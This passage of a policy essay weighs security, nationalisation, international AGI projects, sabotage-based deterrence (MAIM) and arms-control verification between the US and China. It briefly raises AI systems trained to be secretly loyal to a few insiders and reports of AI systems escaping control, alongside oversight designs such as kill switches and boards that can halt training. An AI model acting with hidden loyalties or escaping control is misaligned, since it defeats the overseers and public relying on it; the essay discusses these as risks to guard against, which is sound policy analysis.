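Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If they are right, a merged project that hired those companies' researchers would also hire some of the spies, unless its vetting caught them. Respondents to Dean's small workshop poll put the chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 researchers at 51 percent. At the same rate, the chance for 600 researchers would be 88 percent, whether they worked in one project or in three companies. But a merger could let a single spy learn every company's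 methods instead of just one company's, if the project didn't keep its teams apart.

Another problem is that an enemy could stop a highly centralised project with a single attack, as *The Manhattan Trap* points out. Spreading the data centres across several states would make this harder, but intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that the links between the sites would then be too vulnerable to spies.

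### Whether lighter measures would come too late

Aschenbrenner expects regulation to be far too slow for an intelligence explosion. He imagines officials having to decide within days whether to delay a training run because the model might be dangerous, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights. This is a good argument for giving somebody the authority to act quickly, but it is less convincing about security, because by then it would be too late to start on secure buildings and chips. Aschenbrenner accepts this and wants the government to step in a couple of years beforehand.

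State ownership wouldn't in itself speed up construction. A government could do that by giving the project priority for scarce parts and relaxing planning rules, but it could do the same for a private company. It can also compel a company without buying it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act may allow a president to make companies accept defence contracts, and even to control the supply of computing power so tightly that nobody else could train a frontier model. The extent of these powers is disputed. Still, in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, though it owned no part of the company.

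The United States has never required frontier AI companies to meet a federal security standard high enough to stop foreign states, so such a standard is untested. Supporters of a state-run project could reply that by the time anyone knows whether it works, it may be too late to try anything else. The best answer is to start with measures that would be useful with or without a project, such as secure data centres that a company could use now and a government project could take over later. Forethought recommends such work, and Harris and Harris say that many of their own recommendations don't depend on a national project.

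A merger would also take time, because the companies have different code and chips and have been rivals for years. If it took six months and American research ran at half speed meanwhile, the United States would lose three months of its lead of about seven. In the earlier example, a theft cut the lead by five months, from seven to two. If security were the only benefit, the merger would therefore have to lower the chance of theft by 60 percentage points to be worth the delay. That number would be smaller if the merged project then moved faster by pooling everyone's chips, or if a theft just before an intelligence explosion set the United States back more than five months. But if a company with help is already fairly secure, no merger could reduce the risk by that much.

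Some researchers might refuse to join a state-run project. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter in early 2026 urging their companies not to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The letter doesn't show how many of them would quit over a government project, and some might prefer it to working for a company. *The Manhattan Trap* says that the strictest security measures, such as intense surveillance, might also keep talented people away. This would harm both research and security, because people who left would take algorithmic insights with them.

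### The Manhattan Project as a model

In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) cites this in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* as one of many comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, and argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy.

The original Manhattan Project was less centralised than many people imagine. The army directed it, but companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built and ran much of the equipment, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos. Its three main sites were in New Mexico, Tennessee and Washington State. In these respects it resembled Gladstone's partnership more than a government department.

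The Manhattan Project was also slow to start. Einstein's letter about the bomb reached President Roosevelt in October 1939, but the full-scale effort began only at the end of 1941. Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and Szilard thought official sluggishness delayed the bomb by at least a year. Aschenbrenner tells this story himself and expects the government to be just as late and clumsy with AI, but he thinks it would still catch up, as it did in the war.

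The Manhattan Project had to balance secrecy against collaboration, and an AI project would have to do the same. The army wanted to restrict what scientists knew about each other's work. But J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos, insisted that researchers there should discuss their work with each other because it helped them solve problems, and those researchers included the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs.

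The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weakest on how a state-run project would start. In 1941 no company was building atomic bombs, so the government didn't have to merge competitors or persuade their shareholders. The frontier AI companies already have investors, many millions of customers and staff who could easily work elsewhere. The Manhattan Project also stayed secret from most of Congress and, as Aschenbrenner notes, from the vice president, but everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that a superintelligence project would use far too much electricity to hide from China.

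### Provoking the race

An American project could set off the race it was meant to win, because China would know about it from the start. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the United States could avoid a serious risk of war only if one of three things happened. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no rival to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but this is unlikely to work. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be very close, and the United States wouldn't have the long lead that was supposed to leave time for safety.

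This argument depends on two assumptions that its opponents also make: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. Someone who rejects either assumption has less reason to worry about war, but also less reason to want a crash project. Rendall and colleagues warn more specifically that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

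Harris and Harris accept that a state-run project would encourage China to speed up its own work and try to disrupt America's. They reply that China is already racing and could hardly try much harder. Part of their evidence is that the Bank of China announced its 1 trillion yuan investment within days of Stargate, OpenAI's private data-centre project. A plan of that size probably took much longer than that to prepare, so the timing is weak evidence of a race. Most of the public evidence suggests that China wasn't yet racing to AGI, in which case it may still be able to try much harder.

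Their other reply is more persuasive. A private American company on the verge of superintelligence might alarm China just as much as a government project, because China would fear what the AI could do, whoever owned it. But Chinese officials can attribute much of what a company does to the profit motive, and would find it much harder to explain away an official project that included a team for disrupting Chinese AI.

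### Who would control the project

Aschenbrenner thinks the government should control superintelligence for the same reason it controls the armed forces. He argues that courts, elections and a tradition of generals refusing illegal orders have limited American leaders for centuries, whereas the special arrangements AI companies made to control themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". He adds that a private chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government.

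An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, which makes nuclear weapons an awkward example of a safe chain of command. Gibbons compares this with the power of company heads such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei to release their models, and thinks the comparison helps show the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with that power. Moving control of superintelligence from a chief executive to a president would not by itself remove the danger.

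Forethought considers concentration of power the main reason to oppose a single project. If several companies have similar AI, each has the expertise to notice when another is abusing its position, and each has to sell good models to outsiders to keep up. A single project would have no American competitor to expose it and less reason to share its best AI with anyone. It would also be closer to the government, leaving fewer independent groups able to resist either. A few people might even train the AI to be secretly loyal to them, and fewer outsiders would be able to detect it.

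Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, but it stresses that it is very unsure. It lists security first among the ways it could be wrong. If just one project could be made secure enough, the benefits of merging might outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several projects, but says it has no special expertise in this.

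A careful design could reduce the danger. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should have a central project, but proposes seven safety features in case it does. Under her plan, any technical employee could halt a training run immediately, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A civilian board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would decide by a supermajority whether the project could start training a model, use it internally or give it access to more systems. Employees could challenge a decision anonymously through a representative. A separate division would plan for emergencies such as stolen weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power.

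Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a single project could set one limit for everybody, whereas a company can waive its own limits when a competitor is less careful. China would still be a competitor. She also recognises that a saboteur could misuse the power to halt training, which is one reason for requiring senior approval of any pause longer than about an hour.

Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become immensely powerful. Competition limits a company even against its will, but a later government could abolish the board overseeing a state-run project or fill it with loyal members. Secrecy makes this harder to prevent, because fewer outsiders would know enough to object. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that the Senate confirm the project's main officials would help at the beginning, but senators would then have to rely largely on those officials for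 information about its work.

### Nationalisation for other reasons

Many of the people who called for public ownership in 2026 had reasons other than foreign espionage. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that the "oligarchs" who control AI can't be trusted with people's jobs, freedom or lives. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) proposes turning the two companies into democratically controlled national laboratories if they fail financially. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies. Even Altman said in March that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Futurism.

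In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes all proposals for government control, from full ownership to smaller stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that making officials choose which companies and technical approaches to support would weaken competition and innovation. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. His argument is also relevant to security, because a country that keeps its secrets but innovates more slowly can still lose its lead. It is a weaker response to people who think the technology is too dangerous to leave to competition.

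A takeover for one of these other reasons might do little to prevent theft. A public laboratory meant to spread the benefits of AI would try to give many people access, when keeping out spies means giving access to as few people as possible. A government that owned half a company for the income might also be reluctant to approve security measures that delayed new products.

### A project shared by several democracies

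Aschenbrenner wants Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democratic allies of the United States to join The Project. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb and not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without the other's consent. He would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

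The philosopher William MacAskill gives a much more detailed version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He bases it on Intelsat, an organisation that the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The AGI project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban training frontier models outside the project and pay one or more companies to build AGI for it.

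The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, the other eight founders 15 percent between them, and countries that agreed not to train frontier models 10 percent. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote. The United States could therefore win most votes alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition matters more because the United States might meet the first alone. If companies bought the entire 23 percent and only voting shares counted, it would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. It would still need five of the other founders to agree, so any four could block a major decision.

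MacAskill would back up the voting rules with technology. The project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, who could decrypt them only if at least six agreed. It would place half of its computing power outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to a kill switch for the data centres. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the AGI once it is finished. Dividing the weights would also make them harder to steal from storage, but the project would have to decrypt the model to run it, and a thief could try to take it from the country with the least secure data centre.

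MacAskill acknowledges that involving more countries could make security harder. The Quebec Agreement is a good example, because Fuchs came to the Manhattan Project as part of the British team. But MacAskill thinks an international project might more easily recruit people who wouldn't work for the American government and persuade them to accept strict security. He tentatively prefers such a project to the other realistic options, but worries that it would be bureaucratic and still concentrate a great deal of power.

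His plan encourages China to join as an ordinary member, partly by leaving Taiwan out of the founding group. A country that stayed out but stopped training frontier models would still receive shares, access to the AI and a promise that members wouldn't use the AI to violate its sovereignty. China would then have something to lose by stealing the weights. But it might not trust the promise, since the United States and its allies would hold most of the votes.

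A global project could give China a larger say and therefore less reason to race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that this would require perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states, and that a successful project could become very powerful relative to any country that created it. China would also have less reason to steal the weights if it had a share in them. But the project would still have to protect them from everyone else, including members who wanted their own copy.

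## Sabotage, deterrence and agreement between rival states

A government that can't make its AI impossible to steal can still try to deter theft. Deterrence means persuading someone that an act would do them more harm than good. In debates about AI, the word covers two threats with nearly opposite purposes. A state may threaten to punish whoever steals its AI, which protects its leading companies. It may also threaten to wreck a rival's project before it reaches superintelligence, which makes the leading companies the target.

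### Punishing theft

The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a strategy for deterring theft and sabotage first, but the United States has not said what it would do to a state that stole model weights. Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed and mostly secret policy for officials, plus a short public statement that leaves the exact response open. Sanctions and diplomatic penalties are the obvious responses. No office is responsible for writing such a policy.

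The US government can usually work out who was behind a major cyberattack, according to Gekker and colleagues, but it has more trouble proving it in public. The best evidence may come from sources that an intelligence agency must keep secret. Proof can be hard even when secrecy isn't an issue, as it was in Linwei Ding's espionage case. The sanctions on entities tied to him came three and a half years after he stopped copying Google's files. A president can act on less proof than a court needs, but allies will want to see some of it before they join a response.

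The size of the punishment is another difficulty. Suppose a stolen model is worth $5 billion to the thief, and the victim has a one-in-four chance of discovering the theft and punishes half of the thefts it discovers. The thief is then punished one time in eight, so the penalty has to exceed $40 billion to outweigh the gain on average. Other countries might consider that disproportionate. If the victim caught and punished 80 percent of thefts, a penalty of just over $6 billion would be enough, so improving detection is worth more than threatening harsher punishment.

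Governments also tolerate a great deal of spying because they all do it. After the theft of background-check records from the Office of Personnel Management, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said one had to "kind of salute the Chinese" and that American spies would have done the same if they could. The American government objects much more to spying that helps private companies. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

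Model weights fall on both sides of that line, since they belong to a company but a foreign military might also want them. The United States may not want a strict rule either, in case China develops AGI first and the United States needs to steal it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, the best-known plan for deterring a bid for superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

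Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate the others, and that a state that built it and lost control of it would put everyone in danger. Other powerful states would fear both outcomes, so they will try to disable the project before either can happen. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research, which could set off an intelligence explosion.

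The sabotage would get more severe in steps:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the work, so that the model turns out worse than it should.
3. Open cyberattacks disrupt the data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks destroy the data centres.
5. The rival threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They call the arrangement stable because a state that expects sabotage gains nothing by trying to get ahead of its rivals. It would pay for data centres, then lose months of work or the data centres themselves.

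They also believe that states can already carry out much of this threat. In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier data centres are too big and too hot to put underground easily, that most companies' security is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Fixing all these weaknesses would slow a project down in a race.

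The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could still destroy the other after absorbing a first attack. But under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate, whereas under MAIM it threatens to strike before its rival has done any harm. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses Cold War logic, since the nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, and compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They think it only has to work for some years, until states can check on each other more reliably.

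### Whether a rival could see it coming

A state can't carry out this threat sensibly unless it knows how far along its rival is. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that states often won't know this. A state might mistake a rival's national cloud-computing programme for a crash project and attack needlessly, or it might miss the real project.

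False alarms that a rival is close to superintelligence could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose the chance that a rival is close is 2 percent, and an intelligence agency raises the alarm 80 percent of the time if the rival is close and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. An alarm would then be right only 14 percent of the time. If the chance that the rival is close were 30 percent, an alarm would be right 77 percent of the time. Alarms therefore become more reliable as superintelligence gets nearer, but states also have less time to check them.

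Arnold's main objection is that MAIM relies on counting chips and data centres, when new algorithms may matter as much. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, although a model about that good was in line with existing trends. His worry is still reasonable, because algorithmic progress could make training sites much easier to hide. If it cuts the compute needed for a given result sixfold each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 17,000 in a year and 2,800 in two.

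A state trying to get ahead would probably use better algorithms to do more with all its chips rather than to use fewer. Running huge numbers of AI systems as researchers also takes a lot of compute. Large data centres should therefore remain a useful sign of a serious bid for superintelligence, but an outsider can't tell from the building whether the computers inside are running AI for customers or for research on more capable systems.

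The two countries also wouldn't be equally able to monitor each other's AI projects. Arnold thinks China would find it easier, because American companies are less secure and Chinese ones have close ties to a government that keeps its citizens under heavy surveillance. Chinese companies do publish many of their models, but a secret project to build superintelligence presumably wouldn't. Each side also has reasons to mislead the other, since a government that fears sabotage will want to look further behind than it is.

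### Where the red line is

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that intelligence recursion, in which AI does AI research without human help, be a red line that would justify sabotage. This is clearer than "AGI", which they agree is too vague. But the leading companies already use AI for a growing share of their research, and no change would be visible from outside a company on the day the last human stopped contributing. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks there is no single threshold and that the gap between the rivals' capabilities matters instead. The rivals would then have to agree on how large a gap is intolerable, though neither could measure it precisely.

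Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no state has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. An important difference is that everybody would know if the grid went down, whereas a state might cross the line into automated research without its rivals noticing.

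MAIM's proponents add that governments can clarify the line by talking, and that early sabotage can itself serve as a warning. They also say MAIM works even if nobody can tell who did the sabotage. These two advantages are hard to combine, because a victim that mistakes a damaged training run for a software bug hasn't received a warning.

Whether MAIM works also depends on how long automated research would take to produce superintelligence. Another critic, David Abecassis, suggests it might take days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Months may be enough for a prepared cyberattack, but they leave little time for the gradual escalation and diplomacy that are supposed to keep MAIM from leading to war.

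### Whether it would stop a project or start a war

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) is an early critique by three RAND researchers. As Mazarr later summarised it, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are easier but may only slow a project. At the 40 percent slowdown that Dean assumed for AI 2027, six months of work would take ten. The four-month delay could be very valuable, but the project would still finish.

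Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter a state that badly wanted superintelligence. If a rival destroys its project, the state ends up without superintelligence, as it would have if it had given the project up, and loses only what it spent. If success were worth 100 and a failed attempt cost 5, trying would make sense with any chance of success above about 5 percent. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend heavily on protection and might push it towards less dangerous methods, though this is a smaller benefit than preventing the attempt.

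A state that succeeded before anyone attacked might then be able to block any later attack. This gives the leader a reason to hurry and the follower a reason to strike early, possibly on poor evidence. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a game model in which mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though cooperation would bring more growth.

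Hendrycks and Khoja reply that racing to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They argue that a frightened government would consider sabotage even if nobody had written a theory about it, so it is better to agree on the steps in advance. They also object to calling the threat aggressive, because they see a state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor.

Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are right that its critics can't remove the temptation to sabotage rival AI projects. But the parts of the plan meant to reduce tension, such as inspections and agreed steps for escalation, don't exist yet, while cyberattacks are already possible. A government that adopted only the threat of sabotage would make the situation more dangerous. The threat also depends on the belief that superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage. The political scientist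 James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, which would leave states much less reason to attack each other's data centres. Even if he is right, leaders who believe otherwise could still start a war.

### RAND's alternatives

Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), describes three ways to stop a rival from attacking an AI project. A state can make the attack likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something for leaving the project alone. Threats of retaliation work poorly against covert sabotage, for the same reason they work poorly against theft. Mueller also thinks China might not want to attack. It might let the Americans get to AGI first, steal what it could, and count on being better at using the technology.

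Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI. He admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so his plan relies mainly on resilience: hiding, dispersing and protecting AI facilities, and preparing the rest of society for AI-related attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry harder to disrupt and developing countermeasures to new weapons, whoever is ahead in the race.

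These plans suit a world in which AI improves gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, so that neither side faces sudden, total defeat. A very fast intelligence explosion would give a rival much less reason to trust a promise or wait for its defences to be ready.

### What good security hides

RAND's alternatives and MAIM give opposite advice about security. Mazarr wants to hide and harden AI facilities. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that a company could soon keep out a superpower, and think trying would raise the risk of escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an "opaque, heavily hardened race" would cause panic. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a project can resist sabotage, its rivals can threaten it only with missiles, which is much less stable.

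MAIM therefore requires the leading state to leave its best project open to attack, which usually means leaving it somewhat open to theft. Theft might even make a rival less likely to attack, because a state that can copy the result has less reason to destroy the project. Hendrycks and Khoja say a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer war if it lost hope of either stealing or disrupting the best models. But if its models were stolen, the United States would lose part of its lead and have less time to make its AI safe.

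The conflict is only partial, because a rival needs much less information to judge a project than to copy it. A limit on outgoing data can stop a spy from removing 2 terabytes of weights but still let through a sentence saying that AI systems now do all the research. A company can therefore protect its weights without hiding its progress from a rival. Protecting algorithmic insights does more to hide progress, because it limits what employees know and can say. A spy who gets close enough to judge a new method may also learn how it works. Arnold likewise notes that monitoring a rival is hard to separate from stealing from it.

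A government could reduce the conflict by keeping the weights and methods secret while revealing how large its projects are and what they can do. It would have to give rivals a reason to believe what it revealed.

### What an agreement would have to check

To enforce an agreement not to race to superintelligence, rival states would have to verify how many advanced chips each country has and where they are, whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers, how much of the research AI systems are doing by themselves, and whether there are any secret sites. Counting chips is the easiest of these tasks, though there are a very large number to track. Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because an inspector who looks closely enough to be sure might leave with trade secrets.

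Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI are so alike and so closely connected that checking one means exposing the other. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. Such a cartel could help control weapons, but it doesn't solve the problem of superintelligence, since a civilian system that automates AI research could be the most dangerous of all.

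Technology may make inspection less intrusive. Hendrycks and Khoja mention chips that can prove their location, and AI systems that inspect a data centre. An AI inspector could in principle examine everything, report only whether the rules had been kept, and then be erased, though both sides would first have to trust it. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre to test such methods. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's cooperation.

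States could begin by exchanging safety information. In the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been disastrous for both countries. Reports of AI systems escaping control or helping with biological weapons could be worth sharing for the same reason. Safety methods are harder to share because they can also make models more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both better behaved and much more useful, so a company that shared it early would have strengthened its competitors.

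Openness about safety incidents is a better place to start than openness about capabilities, which is riskier because it can speed up a race as well as slow one down.

### Whether breaking out is too easy

Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement of this kind would be extremely unstable if the race were close. If a lead of a few months is decisive, each side will be tempted to resume work secretly and afraid that the other will. He contrasts this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because the first state to cheat could threaten everyone else.

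The less time a secret project needs, the easier it is to break out of an agreement. If monitors have a 20 percent chance each month of noticing the project, and stopping it takes two months, they have an 89 percent chance of noticing a year-long project in time but only a 36 percent chance for a four-month one. This suggests that an agreement should halt development well before AI can automate its own research, and should limit chips as well as experiments, so that a cheater would need a long time to succeed. An agreement made just before superintelligence would probably be as fragile as Aschenbrenner says.

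The threat of sabotage might also help enforce an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that suspicious states won't accept a halt unless they can detect violations and stop them. On this view, MAIM is a step towards a treaty. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that this requires, among other things, that the United States prefer a negotiated slowdown to a war with China. Most American leaders presumably would if they believed those were the only choices, but they might think China was bluffing.

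Aschenbrenner's objection is also weaker if a few months' lead isn't decisive, because other states could still respond to a cheater's advantage. But that would also make an agreement somewhat less urgent, since losing the race would be less frightening.

### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have started with much smaller promises. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Neither government can easily check whether the other is keeping this promise, but both have good reasons to keep it.

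Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May 2026, and a new discussion of AI safety was one of the summit's main results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders can open a channel without producing much cooperation. Cooperation requires officials to test models, define danger thresholds and coordinate agencies with different interests, and many of the American officials who might do this work change with each administration. A Brookings article, summarised in Observatorio Global UDLAP's *How the U.S. and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, recommends limiting the talks to technical safety problems and leaving out wider political disputes.

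The July talks on distillation produced no concrete commitments, but the "joint guardrails" announced in November suggest that the leaders still want some agreement. There is no public sign that either country has accepted a limit on training or agreed to let the other inspect its data centres.
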